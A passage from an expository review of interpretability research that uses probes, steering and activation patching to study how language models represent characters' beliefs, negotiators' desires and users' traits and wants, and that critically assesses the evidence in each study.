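The steering direction is often the probe's own weights, or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. Suppose a probe uses two activations, with weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = 0. If the activations are (0.5, 1.5), the probe gives a probability of 0.27. Adding w changes them to (1.5, 0.5), and the probability rises to 0.73. Adding w always raises the probe's output, so the rise is not evidence about the model. The useful test is whether the model's own answer changes more than it does with a random direction of the same length.

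### The barista and the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes and steering on stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. The researchers added a sentence saying either that the pitcher contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk, and recorded the activations of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether Noor would believe the sentence and another to predict whether an all-knowing observer would.

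Probes on many attention heads accurately predicted the observer's belief. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. Single words cannot easily explain this result, because "almond" matches Noor's belief when she sees the switch and contradicts it when she doesn't. A probe that added up separate weights for "almond" and "does not see" would therefore fail. However, a model could succeed by combining two simple features: whether the sentence names the milk mentioned last, and whether the story says that Noor saw the switch. This combination would work for these stories, but it would not be a general representation of belief.

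Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's belief as the model's own, which is why their title mentions the self. But the label for the observer's belief also records what is true in the story. A probe that predicts this label shows that the model tracks the milk, which it could do without representing itself as having beliefs.

They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate while the model answered questions about the character's belief. The table shows Mistral's share of correct answers, and the share of scenarios in which each model answered both versions correctly.

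| Direction added | Mistral, character sees the change | Mistral, character does not | Mistral, both | DeepSeek-7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Away from "the observer believes it" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Towards "the character believes it and the observer does not" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

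For Mistral, the last direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, while a random direction had no effect. The third row shows that a direction can help a probe detect the character's belief without changing the model's answers. For DeepSeek, the last direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered it on true beliefs from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of scenarios with both answers correct hardly changed and was slightly lower than with a random direction. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to give the false-belief answer in both versions, without making it better at distinguishing them.

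Directions from this task also had some effect on two others. They raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 0.30 to 0.40 when it had to predict the character's next action. When it had to infer a belief from an action, its accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.38 on false beliefs but fell from 0.91 to 0.73 on true ones.

Later studies found similar results in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also takes video as input, support accurate predictions of a protagonist's belief. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 BigToM scenarios and raised its accuracy from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. BigToM questions normally offer two answers, so unless the study scored them differently, the steered model still did slightly worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.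 They also found that steering increased activity linked to perceiving emotion and reduced activity linked to questioning, and concluded that emotional processing produces the improvement. To show this, they would need to block the emotional activity and check whether the improvement disappeared, because the two occurring together does not establish that one caused the other.

### Following one belief through the layers

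Probes and steering can show that a model has information about a belief without showing how it computes the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole computation for very short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

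The researchers propose that the model uses a *lookback*, which works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to the coat and gives the owner the other half, and later finds the coat by matching the numbers. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are as follows:

1. The model marks the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. These marks are in the activations for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
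2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the activations for "beer", and those for Carla and the cup to the activations for "coffee". These copies are the halves pinned to the coats, and appear in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token, by layer 34.
4. Attention matches these marks with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". The last token holds this mark, without the word itself, in layers 34 to 52.
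5. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses the mark to find the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching. For the last step, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied the activations at its last token into the original run. If those activations already held the answer, the model should output "tea". If they held only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

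The model output "tea" in all 80 cases when the researchers patched layers after 56, and consistently output "beer" when they patched layers 34 to 52. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the proposed mechanism predicts a particular wrong answer that would otherwise be hard to explain.

Other stories state that Bob can see what Carla does. The model seems to create another mark for the sentence about seeing, and use it to look up information about Carla when the question is about Bob. The researchers copied the activations for that sentence from a story in which Bob can see into one in which he can't. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. From layer 31, copying the activations for the question and answer had the same effect. Between those two ranges, the researchers had to copy both sets of activations, as one would expect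 if the mark at the sentence has to match a copy at the question and answer. With only two characters, they could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

The researchers found evidence of the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and with BigToM stories. But the main experiments used only 80 stories, all of which the model already answered correctly, so they explain only its successes. The stories are also an easy test of belief because nobody secretly changes anyone else's drink. A character who misses an action therefore doesn't know what the drink is, rather than having a false belief about it. The first mechanism would work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", which has nothing to do with her mind. Only the part that handles seeing is specific to what people know.

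In another 2025 study, Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters, or learned weights, that matter most on theory-of-mind tasks. Changing as few as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters noticeably lowered its scores. The same changes also damaged its general understanding of language and its ability to find information in a text, and the researchers linked them to the part of the model that encodes word position. These parameters therefore don't seem to be specific to theory of mind. A model that lost track of word order would presumably fail theory-of-mind tasks too.

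### Desires and intentions in a negotiation

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs. In one of their tasks, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood for a trip, and each item has a high, medium or low priority for each person. The researchers had one copy of a language model read the dialogue, then inserted its activations from one layer into a second copy, which answered questions about the speakers' mental states. The table shows the percentage of questions about one speaker that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly.

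| Source of activations | Desire | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 39.8 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Layer 0 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 12.7 |
| Layer 2 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| Layer 10 | 22.4 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Layer 24 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers. This doesn't follow from the table, because activations in the first few layers still contain much of the dialogue's wording. The second copy could infer what the speakers want from that wording, much as it would from the dialogue itself, which would explain why the early layers score about the same as the model without patching. The low scores for later layers could mean that the information has disappeared, or that it is in a form the second copy cannot use. The researchers also trained ordinary probes, which did best in early layers too, but the probes could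 also be relying on the dialogue's wording if it reveals the answers.

They then trained the early layers of the first copy to produce activations from which the second copy would answer correctly. They call this steering, although it changes the model's weights rather than adding a fixed direction to its activations. Accuracy on one speaker's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.4 to 51.5 per cent. They also tested whether the trained model negotiated better by having three graduate students rate replies from 0 to 1 without knowing which method had produced them.

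| Method (Llama-3-8B) | Understanding of mental states | Coherence | Negotiation strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| Training applied more widely, on the same data | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |

CoSToM's largest advantage is in the first column, where a reply could score 1.0 if it used phrases such as "you believe that", but about 0.8 if it showed the same understanding implicitly. CoSToM may therefore have gained partly by mentioning mental states more often. Its advantage over the wider training in negotiation strategy, which depends less on such phrases, is only 0.035. The experiment also did not test whether changing the represented desire, for instance from water to firewood, would change the model's offer.

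### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may also represent the person it is talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them correct it. Probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. If the user changes one of these estimates, the system steers the activations and generates a new answer. Nineteen people, most with a background in science or technology, tried it by asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot, one that displayed the estimates, and one that also let them change them.

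Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined how much of the probes' accuracy comes from the wording of the conversations. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but a classifier that saw only short sequences of words or characters from the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's traits, so they gave plenty of clues. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. He proposes measuring how much a probe adds beyond such a simple classifier:

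share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the simple classifier's accuracy, and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy given the full input. Suppose a probe scores 0.97 and the ceiling is 1. The probe recovers 40 per cent of the possible improvement if the simple classifier, using words alone, scores 0.95, and 94 per cent if it scores 0.49. Garg found a result like the second when he trained probes to predict whether a statement is true and tested them on a different kind of statement, so wording does not explain every successful probe.

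Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied real conversations and adversarial prompts. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, covering 13 traits such as income, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. They then learned two maps, A and B:

v = A h and h′ = h + B v

Here h is the model's activations after the conversation, and v compresses them into 128 numbers. The second equation adds v to the activations of a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. A and B are therefore trained to reproduce the model's inferences about the user, which may be false.

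The researchers then tried to change these inferences, for example by adding the difference between the average v for users the model took to be women and the average for users it took to be men. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of answers about the targeted trait, compared with 21 per cent for a direction computed from the original activations and 13 per cent for a random direction. It also changed 37 per cent of answers about other traits, so the model does not represent the traits separately. The comparison favours the new method, because it was trained to reproduce answers to this kind of question. Changing the inferred traits also affected some open-ended answers, such as film recommendations, and the inferred intent affected how often the model refused requests.

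Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user can fail in ordinary conversation. With Llama, such a probe scored 0.99 out of 1 on new explicit statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The model may use different activations to reach the same conclusion about a person who says her income is low and a person who asks for cheap hotels.

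### From a represented want to a reply

Most of these traits describe who the user is, and only a few concern what the user wants. Kwon (2026) studied one such want directly in *They Infer What You Meant*. Someone who shares a birdhouse they built may want the chatbot to recognise the achievement or to point out flaws. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that ended with identical words and differed only in an opening clause that showed which response the person wanted.

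A probe on Qwen2.5-3B identified the want with 1.00 accuracy, even for phrasings it had not seen in training. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 on the same test. When the messages implied the want without stating it, for instance by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, probes on six models scored 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 for counting words. Probes also worked on two models before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Kwon concludes that models learn to represent these wants from ordinary text but do not always act on them. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a model represents from how it uses that information, and argues that later training can change how the information is used.

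When people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B withheld feedback only 65 per cent of the time. Steering raised this to 98 per cent. Three of the six models showed such a gap, and the others already withheld unwanted feedback at least 82 per cent of the time. Three human raters who did not know which replies were steered confirmed the improvement on a smaller sample.

This links a represented want to behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because the learned direction only narrowly beat the strongest random one. As a control, Kwon steered 24 conversations each way, towards criticism and towards recognition, and counted how many more replies contained feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 replies for the learned direction and 13 for the strongest of 48 random directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15.

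Steering towards recognition also made the two smaller Qwen models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. The share who received feedback fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent. Kwon attributes this to the model treating everyone as wanting recognition. Kwon argues that steering did not simply suppress feedback, because the learned direction is almost at right angles to the direction that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But two very different changes to the activations can have the same effect on a reply. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that a direction can change an answer without recreating any state the model computes by itself.

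The layer at which steering works does not settle the question either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering did almost nothing there and worked at layer 28. This fits Kwon's view that the model represents the want before using it. But steering might work better in later layers for any feature, and Kwon did not run the same test on a want that the model normally acts on.

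Kwon also tested a second contrast, between people who want someone to listen to their problem and people who want it solved. Probes identified the implied want 71 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for counting words. But in the two models Kwon steered, random directions could change the replies more than the learned direction did, so this experiment found no specific link between the represented want and behaviour.

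An ordinary instruction can work as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted, it avoided unwanted feedback 93 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from the 98 per cent with steering. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure from 65 to 45 per cent.

These experiments cover what someone wants from a single reply or which supplies they want for a trip. None of them tests for a person's lasting values or anything like a reward function that the model could use to predict many different choices. Kwon's messages also make clear what the sender wants. Someone who shares a birdhouse without saying why may want both praise and advice, and a probe trained to choose between the two could not show that they want both.
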